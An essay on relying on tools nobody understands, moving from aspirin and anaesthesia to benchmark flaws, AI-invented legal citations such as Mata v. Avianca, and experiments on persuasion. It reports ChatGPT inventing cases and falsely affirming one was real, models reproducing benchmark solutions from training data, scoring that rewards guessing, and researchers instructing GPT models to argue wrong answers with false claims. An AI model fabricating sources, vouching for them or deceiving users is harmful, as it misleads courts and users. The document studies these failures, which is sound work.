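A driver who does not understand a car depends on engineers who do, but people took some medicines for decades before anyone understood how they worked. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at the German company Bayer, made the first pure sample of acetylsalicylic acid in 1897. Bayer's research director tested it in animals, and the company began selling it as Aspirin in 1899, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, a review of anti-inflammatory drugs. For the next 72 years, patients, doctors and the manufacturer did not know how it worked. In 1971, John Vane showed that it blocks the formation of prostaglandins, hormone-like substances that govern several processes in the body, according to the Nobel Prize's *John R. Vane*.

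How general anaesthesia works is still partly unknown. More than 300 million patients a year receive it (*Windows to Consciousness*, 2025). Researchers first explained it by the drugs' effects on fats, then on proteins, and now on circuits of neurons. They know a good deal about individual drugs, but it is still unclear how such different drugs all produce unconsciousness, according to *Common functional mechanisms underlying dynamic brain network changes across five general anesthetics*, a 2024 study in rats.

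These medicines are the best support for premise 2 of the tool argument, that operating knowledge is enough for safe use. Owners of drills and cars can learn how to use them from people who know how they work, but aspirin's users could not, because nobody knew how it worked.

At first, people judged medicines mostly by experience, which is unreliable even for a painkiller, because most headaches pass without treatment. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning patients by chance to the drug or to a dummy pill or older treatment, then comparing the groups. The comparison can show whether the drug helped, which no single patient can tell, and it doesn't require knowing how the drug works.

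### Opaque to whom?

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the parts of it that bear on whether to believe its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) split this knowledge into the ability to access every step and the ability to check every step in a finite time. Someone who knows a computer's circuits well could do both for a program that only displays "hello world", so the program is not opaque to that person.

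By this definition, whether a thing is opaque depends on the person and the time. A gearbox is opaque to the driver but not to its designers. Probably no engineer knows everything about a modern car, but nearly every part has someone who fully understands it.

A language model's developers know its architecture and training procedure and can look up every number inside it, but they can't say in any detail how those numbers lead to a particular answer. A model with 100 billion internal numbers performs roughly 200 billion operations for each word or piece of a word, so a person checking the arithmetic by hand at one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years for the first word. The check would show only that the computer had multiplied correctly.

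Simulations of the climate or of an epidemic are also essentially opaque, because they take far too many steps for anyone to follow. Durán and Formanek wrote about such simulations, which scientists use with good reason. But the people who write a simulation choose its equations and know what each part stands for. The numbers in a language model come from the training procedure, and nobody decided what any of them should mean.

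### Testing in place of explanation

Philosophers have used medicine to make a general argument about what justifies trust. Structural engineers can justify trust in a bridge by explaining how it stands up, because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors often can't explain a treatment this way. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, but it is still uncertain why it works. Aristotle noticed that people with experience and no theory often do better than people with only theory.

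Convincing explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials showed that this theory was wrong. In another trial, researchers gave large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although someone had a reason to expect each one to work.

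If this is right, a hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems should take the more accurate one, even if only the other comes with an explanation. An explanation does not help a patient whose disease the system missed. People who ask for explanations often want something else, such as assurance that the system is accurate or fair, and a good test may provide that more directly.

One much-discussed case seems to be a counterexample. A neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than its rivals, but it ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using the ranking to decide who could go home would have endangered them. The researchers chose a less accurate system whose handling of asthma they could see and correct.

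Defenders of testing reply that the network had correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, death under the usual care. The danger came from using it to decide who needs care, a different task for which nobody had validated it. They propose treating such systems as regulators treat drugs, by naming the task, testing the system on that task, and discouraging every other use. This reply is sound, but no accuracy score would have revealed the mismatch between the two tasks. To find it, somebody had to look at how the system ranked asthmatics and know how hospitals treat them.

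In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes a position between the two sides. He argues that opacity in medical AI matters to the extent that it stops people from ensuring that a system will work beyond the data it learned from, or stops clinicians from making good decisions with it. This seems the right approach because it makes the importance of opacity depend on what someone is trying to do.

### When a reliable process is enough

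Durán and Formanek generalize the case for testing. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, even if nobody can follow all the steps.

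Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that the process is reliable. In their view, a researcher who trusts a simulation because it passed some check must be able to give reasons for trusting the check. They concede that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it and that its results match measurements of the world. (Verification has a narrower meaning here than checking a single output.) The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether differently built models give the same result. The third is the record of past successes and failures with similar techniques, and the fourth is expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own.

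Their example of robustness compares two simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into regions linked by travel. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both, but it infected 5% to 10% more of the population in the regional simulation. The researchers could explain the gap because the regional simulation left out most of the detail of who meets whom. So even when relying on outside evidence, they used knowledge of how the simulations were built.

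### A stricter standard than for people?

Another defence of opaque systems compares them with human decision-makers. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that critics hold automated decision tools to an unrealistic standard, possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. A judge or a doctor can give reasons for a decision, but may have constructed them afterwards to justify it. Zerilli and colleagues would accept from a machine the kind of explanation we accept from a person, in terms of aims and reasons, without requiring an account of its internal architecture.

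Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues ask why people object to unexplained decisions by algorithms when judges, recruiters and doctors need not explain all of theirs. According to Young (2022), they suspect that we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. The illusion of explanatory depth would then apply to people as well as to devices.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that people are opaque but argues that this is no reason to trust equally opaque AI systems as much. He argues that human decision processes developed slowly and are much the same from person to person, while AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and serve different goals. He cites fears that an advanced AI might follow its instructions in a catastrophic way no human would choose, and that AI might find new and better hidden forms of discrimination.

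Hill offers no measurements, and he overstates how uniform human judgement is. But he has found a real gap in the argument. We have long experience of how people go wrong, and we have built second opinions, appeals and professional exams around it. He concedes that there might be no relevant difference between an opaque AI and us if there were only one kind, it changed as slowly as we do, and we had watched it for a long time. His objection is therefore mainly to instability, which doesn't apply to aspirin, since it remained the same molecule throughout the 72 years when its workings were unknown.

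Explanations in terms of reasons also have a limit. The image classifier that relied on snow had a technical fault. Saying that it "took the husky for a wolf" is the kind of explanation we accept from people, but it leaves out the role of the snow.

### What a drug trial fixes

A drug trial tests one substance at a stated dose, for a stated condition, in a stated kind of patient, and its organisers decide beforehand which outcome to count. If the drug does well, the manufacturer sells that substance for that use. Doctors go beyond the evidence because their patients are often older or sicker than the people in the trial, but they know what the trial covered, so they know when they are extrapolating.

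Almost none of this is fixed for a chatbot. Its developer replaces the underlying model every few months. Its users ask about anything, from tax to chest pain, and each words the request differently. Wording can change the answer, as it did when the model asked "Are you sure?" just once went on to place the Taj Mahal in Australia. Many requests also have no agreed outcome to count.

The closest equivalent to a drug trial for an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. A benchmark gives an average score, which can hide poor results on the tasks a particular user needs. Suppose a benchmark has 900 routine questions and 100 unusual ones, and a model answers 97% of the routine questions and 40% of the unusual ones correctly. The model would score 91.3%, but someone who asks only unusual questions would get wrong answers more often than right ones.

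Users can run their own trial, but it costs more than most people would expect. In the earlier example, the decision whether to check an answer changed at an error rate of 2.5%. To conclude with the usual 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that, a user would have to check 119 answers on typical tasks and find no errors. (If the true rate were 2.5%, the chance of getting 119 right answers would be 0.975 to the power of 119, or just under 5%.) At $10 a check, the trial would cost $1,190. The user may have to repeat it when the developer replaces the model.

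The kinds of evidence that Durán and Formanek list are also weaker here. Verification, in their sense, compares a program with the mathematical model it should compute, and nobody has written equations for a correct answer about tax law. Each new system has a shorter track record than the one it replaces, and they warn that a method that has worked in one domain may be unreliable in another. Expert judgement is weakened least, but it helps only users who are experts, which is close to what Baratella said about professionals who know their work.

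All this counts against general chatbots more than against AI in general. A system resembles a drug quite closely if it only sorts photographs of retinas into diseased and healthy, and its maker leaves it unchanged after testing. A company could also keep to one version of a language model, use it only to sort customer complaints into six categories, and test it on a few hundred complaints that its own staff had sorted. The company would then have respectable evidence that the model is reliable at this task, without knowing how it works.

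### A test that was itself faulty

Relying on testing also requires a good test. SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard measure of how well AI systems repair software. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems and 500 had been kept. Every problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and writes a change. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the result, and the change counts as correct only if it passes them all.

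In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In one, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, although the report described only one.

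Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them except by luck or prior knowledge, a flawless programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%, so the remaining differences between leading models had little to do with their skill.

The audit also found an error in the opposite direction. OpenAI used a model to test three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that the problems had been in their training data. All three reproduced details of some problems or of the official repairs. One produced an official repair, with the exact line numbers, when given little more than the problem's reference number. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't be trained on the results.

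OpenAI created the benchmark and sells models tested on it, so it has a stake in the findings. But it published the individual problems and the models' responses, so others can check its claims. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the share of faulty problems in the whole set is uncertain.

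Medicine has had faulty trials too, and the audit is partly a success because testers found and published the defects. But developers had reported the scores for 18 months, and a programmer using them to choose a model could not have known what was wrong. Users also sometimes ask several chatbots the same question and take agreement as confirmation. The audit weakens the case for doing this, because models from three competing companies had retained material from the same public sources and may also share the same mistakes.

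### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained network to make it less opaque. They can identify some internal patterns that influence an output, and test that influence by altering a pattern and seeing whether the output changes. This work helps them find and study faults, but it does not yet give ordinary users a dependable account of how a long answer arose.

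Even a complete account of how a model works might not tell a user whether its answer is correct. Suppose researchers could prove that a model gave a date because it had learned that date from its training text. The date would still be wrong if the text was wrong, so the user would do better to look the date up.

Some models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which can be useful to read. OpenAI found one sign of the benchmark's trouble this way. While working on a problem, GPT-5.2 wrote that a certain setting had perhaps been added to the software around version 4.1. The hidden tests required that setting, but the fault report did not explicitly call for it. The remark was revealing to people who knew the tests and were looking for leaks, but most users would have taken it for ordinary competence. Written reasoning may also leave out some of what shaped an answer.

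### What opacity alone proves

The medicines show that it can be reasonable to rely on something without understanding how it works, but people then can't easily predict what it will do in cases they haven't tried. An engineer can calculate how a bridge will carry a load it has never carried. Nobody could have worked out from aspirin's effect on headaches that it would also act against blood clots. *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's mechanism, reports that the explanation came after Vane's discovery, when researchers found that aspirin alters an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that help clots to form. Without such knowledge, each new use needs its own test. That is manageable for a drug with a handful of uses, but much harder for a chatbot, whose users invent new ones every day.

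People can rely on a medicine without overseeing it, as they can with a driverless taxi. A doctor may know from a trial that a drug works for 80 patients in 100, but only finds out at the next appointment whether it worked for a particular patient. Similarly, a good benchmark result can justify a policy of accepting a model's answers, but it doesn't help anyone pick out the wrong ones.

Anaesthetists come closer to real oversight of something they do not fully understand. They monitor the patient's breathing, heart rate and blood pressure throughout the operation and adjust the dose. This is better evidence for the tool argument than somebody taking an aspirin, because the anaesthetist can notice trouble and correct it in time. But anaesthetists can correct only problems that produce noticeable signs. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State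 Organization*, points out that a patient who neither responds during an operation nor remembers it afterwards may still have had some conscious experience, particularly under ketamine. The usual signs are not enough to detect this, so Kordas wants assessments that suit each drug and take account of how it acts on cells and circuits.

Someone who reads a plausible but wrong answer from a model is in a similar position. This would be true even if the model's makers understood every step that produced the answer, because the reader would still see only the answer.

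## Court filings with invented citations

Someone who sees only a model's answer can still check it against another source, and legal citations are among the easiest answers to check. The American citation "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" gives the volume and page of a series of law reports, the court and the year. Anyone can type it into a free website to see whether the decision is there. Yet lawyers in many countries have filed documents that rely on nonexistent decisions generated by language models. Specialists call these hallucinations.

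### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year limit under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. His lawyers wanted to reply that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that time limit.

*Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how the lawyer Steven Schwartz did the research. He had practised for about 30 years, always in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case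 law, specific holdings and "more cases", ChatGPT described decisions that fitted each request. Six of the decisions that ended up before the court did not exist, and a legal database would have returned nothing for them.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the document on March 1. LoDuca had checked its style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers became the first to report the error. They told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support Mata's points. The judge also searched for the cases without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to supply copies.

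Schwartz had confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases through his research service. He had also looked up *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, whose citation is quoted above, but could not find it and supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. On April 25 the lawyers sent the court excerpts of the invented decisions.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. In one statement to the court, he suggested that this answer had reassured him, but in a later one he said he had asked only after becoming suspicious and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. On either account, asking ChatGPT could not verify the case, because ChatGPT had invented it.

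The invented opinion in *Varghese* named three real judges and had a docket number, but it began with a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and thought anyone who read the opening passages would have noticed the problems. But Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the brief, and his own side described him as completely unfamiliar with the bankruptcy question.

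Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He suggested that things might have gone differently if they had admitted the mistake when Avianca pointed it out.

### Later cases

In England, lawyers for Frederick Ayinde filed a claim against the London Borough of Haringey that cited five fictitious cases. His solicitors called these "minor citation errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). The judge could not establish that AI was to blame, because an invented citation doesn't show how it was produced. He referred the legal team, which included a very junior barrister, to their regulators. In June 2025 the High Court considered the matter together with another case of fictitious citations. It decided not to start contempt proceedings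 against the two lawyers involved, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025).

*England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited an imaginary precedent. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have chosen to use a chatbot.

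The court in *Mata* was one of the safeguards against invented citations, but in a striking American case of 2026 that safeguard failed. A federal court in Mississippi had issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricts teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appellate decision that does not exist, misidentified parties, quoted invented passages of the law and attributed declarations to fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court disagreed, vacated the injunction in the case and ordered that another judge take over.

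### A count is not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps the best-known list of such cases. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. By November 23, 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and says there are not that many cases, all things considered.

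He may be right, but the count can't establish it, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Charlotin logged 1,273 cases in the first nine months of 2026. If people used AI for 100,000 filings in that time, about 1.3% led to a recorded case; if they used it for 10 million, about 0.013% did. The count also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

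The decline is also hard to interpret. Fewer recorded cases could mean better models, more careful lawyers or judges who no longer think the problem worth mentioning. The counts for recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that his list had 712 cases at the end of 2025. The quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years, so he seems to have added more than 200 older cases since then.

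Such lists also cannot show who makes the most mistakes. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of his 100 British entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers. He warns that these figures do not show how the groups' error rates compare. People without lawyers may use chatbots for more of their filings, in which case they would appear more often even if they were as careful as lawyers.

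Scientific papers allow a better calculation, because researchers can count all the references. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and flagged 4,046 as fabricated, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026, or roughly one fabricated reference in every 176 papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) estimates far more, with 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone, from 111 million references in a wider range of papers. The large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which papers researchers search and what they count as invented. Both audits also cover papers whether or not their authors used AI.

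### Why an invented citation looks right

A drill that slips leaves a visible scratch, but an invented citation looks like a real one, with a court, a year and a page number. This is because developers train language models to produce text that is likely given their training text. A citation without a page number would be unlikely, but a wrong page number looks just as likely as the right one unless the model has retained that particular case.

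In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues explain mathematically why training leads to such errors. Three of the four work at OpenAI. Their test uses a model's own probabilities to sort statements into true and false, when half are true and half are false. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when there are far more possible false statements than true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. When these terms are small, a model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will produce errors at least about 20% of the time.

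Sorting is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling. It is hard for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help with the next person's. Kalai and colleagues asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only if it was known, and got three different wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. They reason that when many facts appear only once, many more probably do not appear at all.

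A legal citation combines both kinds of information. A model can learn the format from many examples, but the volume and page of a particular case are as arbitrary as a birthday. The model therefore gets the format right, which is the part readers can judge at a glance.

This explains why errors arise, but a model could still output "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to teach this because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, Model A outputs "I don't know", while Model B guesses and is right one time in ten.

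| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with 1 point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 73 | 27 | 0 | 73 | 46 |

Model B scores higher than Model A under the usual scoring, although it gives 27 wrong answers and Model A gives none. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right raises the expected score slightly. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. If it loses nine points, the guess must be more than 90% likely to be right. That rule would be closer to a lawyer's situation, since a missing citation weakens an argument but an invented one can lead to a penalty.

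OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it gave no specific answer to the other 52%. A ranking by correct answers alone would put the older model first.

Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how they score the main benchmarks, and think adding a few hallucination tests will not be enough. The incentive they describe is real, but they do not measure how much of the problem it causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones. Training on their ratings can also reward a confident invention.

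Some researchers are more pessimistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Xu and colleagues disagree with Kalai and colleagues partly over what counts as a hallucination. Xu and colleagues include any departure from the correct output, whereas Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, though it would be useless.

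### How often current models do it

Good figures for the strongest models of late 2026 are scarce, with or without search, but the most encouraging evidence concerns academic references. Researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 on prompts that had exposed 50 known quirks of earlier models. The newest almost never attributed information to sources that do not exist, and some never did, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. The researchers published this in a blog post without peer review. Invented references also may not soon disappear from people's work. Topaz thinks they have become more common in papers probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

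Search should reduce invented citations, because a model connected to a database can copy a citation from a real document, but it does not eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools are no longer current, so today's rates may be lower. But Charlotin's list for late April 2026 includes three cases in which the tool named is a specialist legal product, from LexisNexis or the rival CoCounsel, and all three involved fabricated cases.

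### Were the lawyers simply careless?

Many lawyers would say that none of this counts against the tool argument. Lyon's father, a retired Air Force pilot, used to tell him to "control the machine", meaning cars and planes. In *Fake Cases Real Consequences*, Lyon (2023) applies this advice to ChatGPT and reads *Mata* as a case of lawyers placing unearned trust in a technology. This reading has plenty of support. LoDuca signed a document without opening any of the cases it cited. In June 2026, *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reported that a corrected brief from an American campaign group's lawyers contained more fake cases.

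This reading is clearly correct on one point. Ignorance of how ChatGPT works does not explain the failure, since Schwartz needed only a search to find out whether *Varghese* existed. By the earlier rule, a search that costs $5 is worth making to avoid a $5,000 penalty if more than one citation in 1,000 is fake.

Schwartz lacked operating knowledge. He searched for *Varghese*, but he believed that ChatGPT could only find cases, not invent them, so he took the failed search as a sign that the case was obscure. Someone who knew that language models invent cases would have concluded from the same search that *Varghese* did not exist. Instruction can supply this knowledge, as premise 3 of the tool argument requires, and the publicity around *Mata* must have supplied it to many lawyers.

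The later cases are harder to explain this way. By 2026 a lawyer could hardly have missed the warnings, so at least some who filed invented citations probably knew the risk and did not check. That is a problem for premise 4, which says that a person with operating knowledge notices the error in time. Unlike a crooked hole, an invented citation goes unnoticed unless the lawyer decides to look it up. Still, we can't tell how often lawyers miss invented citations, because those who find and delete them before filing never appear in Charlotin's database.

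Lawyers also have an advantage over most chatbot users, because their opponents have a reason to check their work. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers reported the problem after only two weeks. Nobody has a similar reason to check a chatbot's advice on somebody's diet or holiday insurance.

### What courts require

The court in *Mata* punished the lawyers under an existing rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs or files a document certifies under this rule that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. The duty continues for as long as they rely on the document. Castel held that lawyers are responsible for the accuracy of what they file, though he found nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. New York's professional rules also require lawyers to correct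 any false statement of law they have made to a court.

Some courts have since become more specific. An amendment to one US state's court rules, quoted by UNC Law Library, requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In *Ayinde* the High Court looked beyond the individual lawyer and wanted heads of chambers and partners in law firms to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI. It warned that in future cases it would ask whether they had done so.

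*Deceptive Dynamics of Generative AI*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, reports that guidance for lawyers also stresses verification. A popular version advises lawyers to treat AI as a keen but inexperienced first-year associate. These duties require lawyers to know that a language model's output may be false and to check it against the original decisions, but not to know how the model works.

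Slaw argues that comparing a model with a junior lawyer is misleading. A junior may misread a case but will rarely make one up. Careful presentation is some evidence of effort in a junior's work, but not in a model's. A junior who has done a task well several times will probably do it well again, but a model may not. The comparison encourages lawyers to supervise, but leads them to look for the wrong mistakes.

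### When the case is real

Invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch. *Varghese* also cited real decisions for things they do not say. One, cited as if it dealt with bankruptcy, was about penalties for lawyers' misconduct. A lawyer who only searched for that case would have found it, with the right name, court and page, and considered it verified.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, a commercial service, analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. Misrepresentations probably make up a larger share of all errors than of those discovered, because an opponent or a clerk can spot a missing case much more easily than a distorted one. Slaw mentions even smaller distortions, such as an altered date or a changed part of a legal test.

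Checking whether cited cases support a brief's arguments takes far more work than checking that they exist. If a brief cites 30 decisions, a lawyer who spends two minutes on each can confirm in an hour that they all exist. Reading each one closely enough to see whether it supports the point might take 40 minutes, or 20 hours in all. It also requires knowledge of the field, which Schwartz lacked. Lawyers always had to read the cases they cited, so the model has not added this work, but a lawyer who does all of it saves much less time than they might expect when they see the finished draft.

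Slaw concludes that the checking may sometimes take more time than the tool saves, and that lawyers should then use the tool in a more limited way or not at all. One suggestion is that lawyers ask a model for search terms and run the search themselves in a legal database. If the terms are bad, the lawyer can see at once that the search returned irrelevant cases or none.

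## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

Unlike court records, experiments can show how often people notice a model's errors, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can count how many people accept them. Researchers can also test premise 3 of the tool argument by having people use the same system several times and seeing whether they learn when to trust it.

### Five conversations with an adviser

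Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. The questions were hard. Students in a preliminary test got 47% right, slightly worse than chance.

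Each participant then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", spending up to five minutes on each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a model OpenAI has since retired. For each question, the researchers assigned it an answer and told it to argue for that answer as effectively as it could, using false claims if necessary. After each conversation, the participant answered the question again.

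The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. A helpful adviser argued for the right answer every time, a mixed adviser half the time and an unhelpful adviser never. Each adviser agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice, so participants couldn't tell from agreement alone which kind of adviser they had. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

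The 123 students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the last question was one that the participant had been very unsure about. Experiment 3, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random. It also made the adviser's job harder by ending with the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer.

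The table shows how many participants switched in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's first answer | Feedback | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and right (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

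People followed the helpful adviser much more than the unhelpful one when they got feedback, but without feedback the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The unhelpful adviser even did slightly better in Experiment 3, but with only about 50 people in each group, the ten-point gap could easily be chance.

Even the people who received feedback learned less than they could have. In Experiment 1, the unhelpful adviser had been wrong all four times, but 61% of participants still switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40% to switch by chance, given how unsure the participants had been. Participants later rated how likely they would be to follow this adviser in real life at an average of 2.5 on a 7-point scale, although many of them had followed it a few minutes before.

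### Noticing an error without learning from it

People who received no feedback resisted some wrong answers. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, it convinced them 81% of the time if its answer was right and 48% if it was wrong. But people who had heard wrong answers trusted the adviser just as much in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. If so, a user can reject several bad answers from a chatbot and be no warier of the next one.

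Confidence gave some protection, mainly to people who were right. Across the four experiments, right and wrong answers were about equally persuasive to participants who were 50% confident. At 90% confidence, the model's success rate was about 17 percentage points higher when it argued for the right answer. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of.

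Participants who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more of the original questions correctly, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking were a little harder to persuade. This is some evidence against the view that users are safe if they know the work, but students rating their own expertise are a poor substitute for professionals, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

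### Other people as advisers

Experiment 4 tested whether people treat advice from an AI differently from advice from a person. Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and had some of them act as advisers. The other advisers were GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, which received the same instructions. Each adviser was either helpful or mixed, and all 263 people receiving advice got feedback.

Over the five conversations, people ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65%. When adviser and participant disagreed in the first conversation, the participant ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%. Trust in the AI began high and fell when feedback exposed its mistakes. By the last conversation, 90% of people switched to a helpful AI's answer and 55% to a mixed AI's. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could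 be due to chance.

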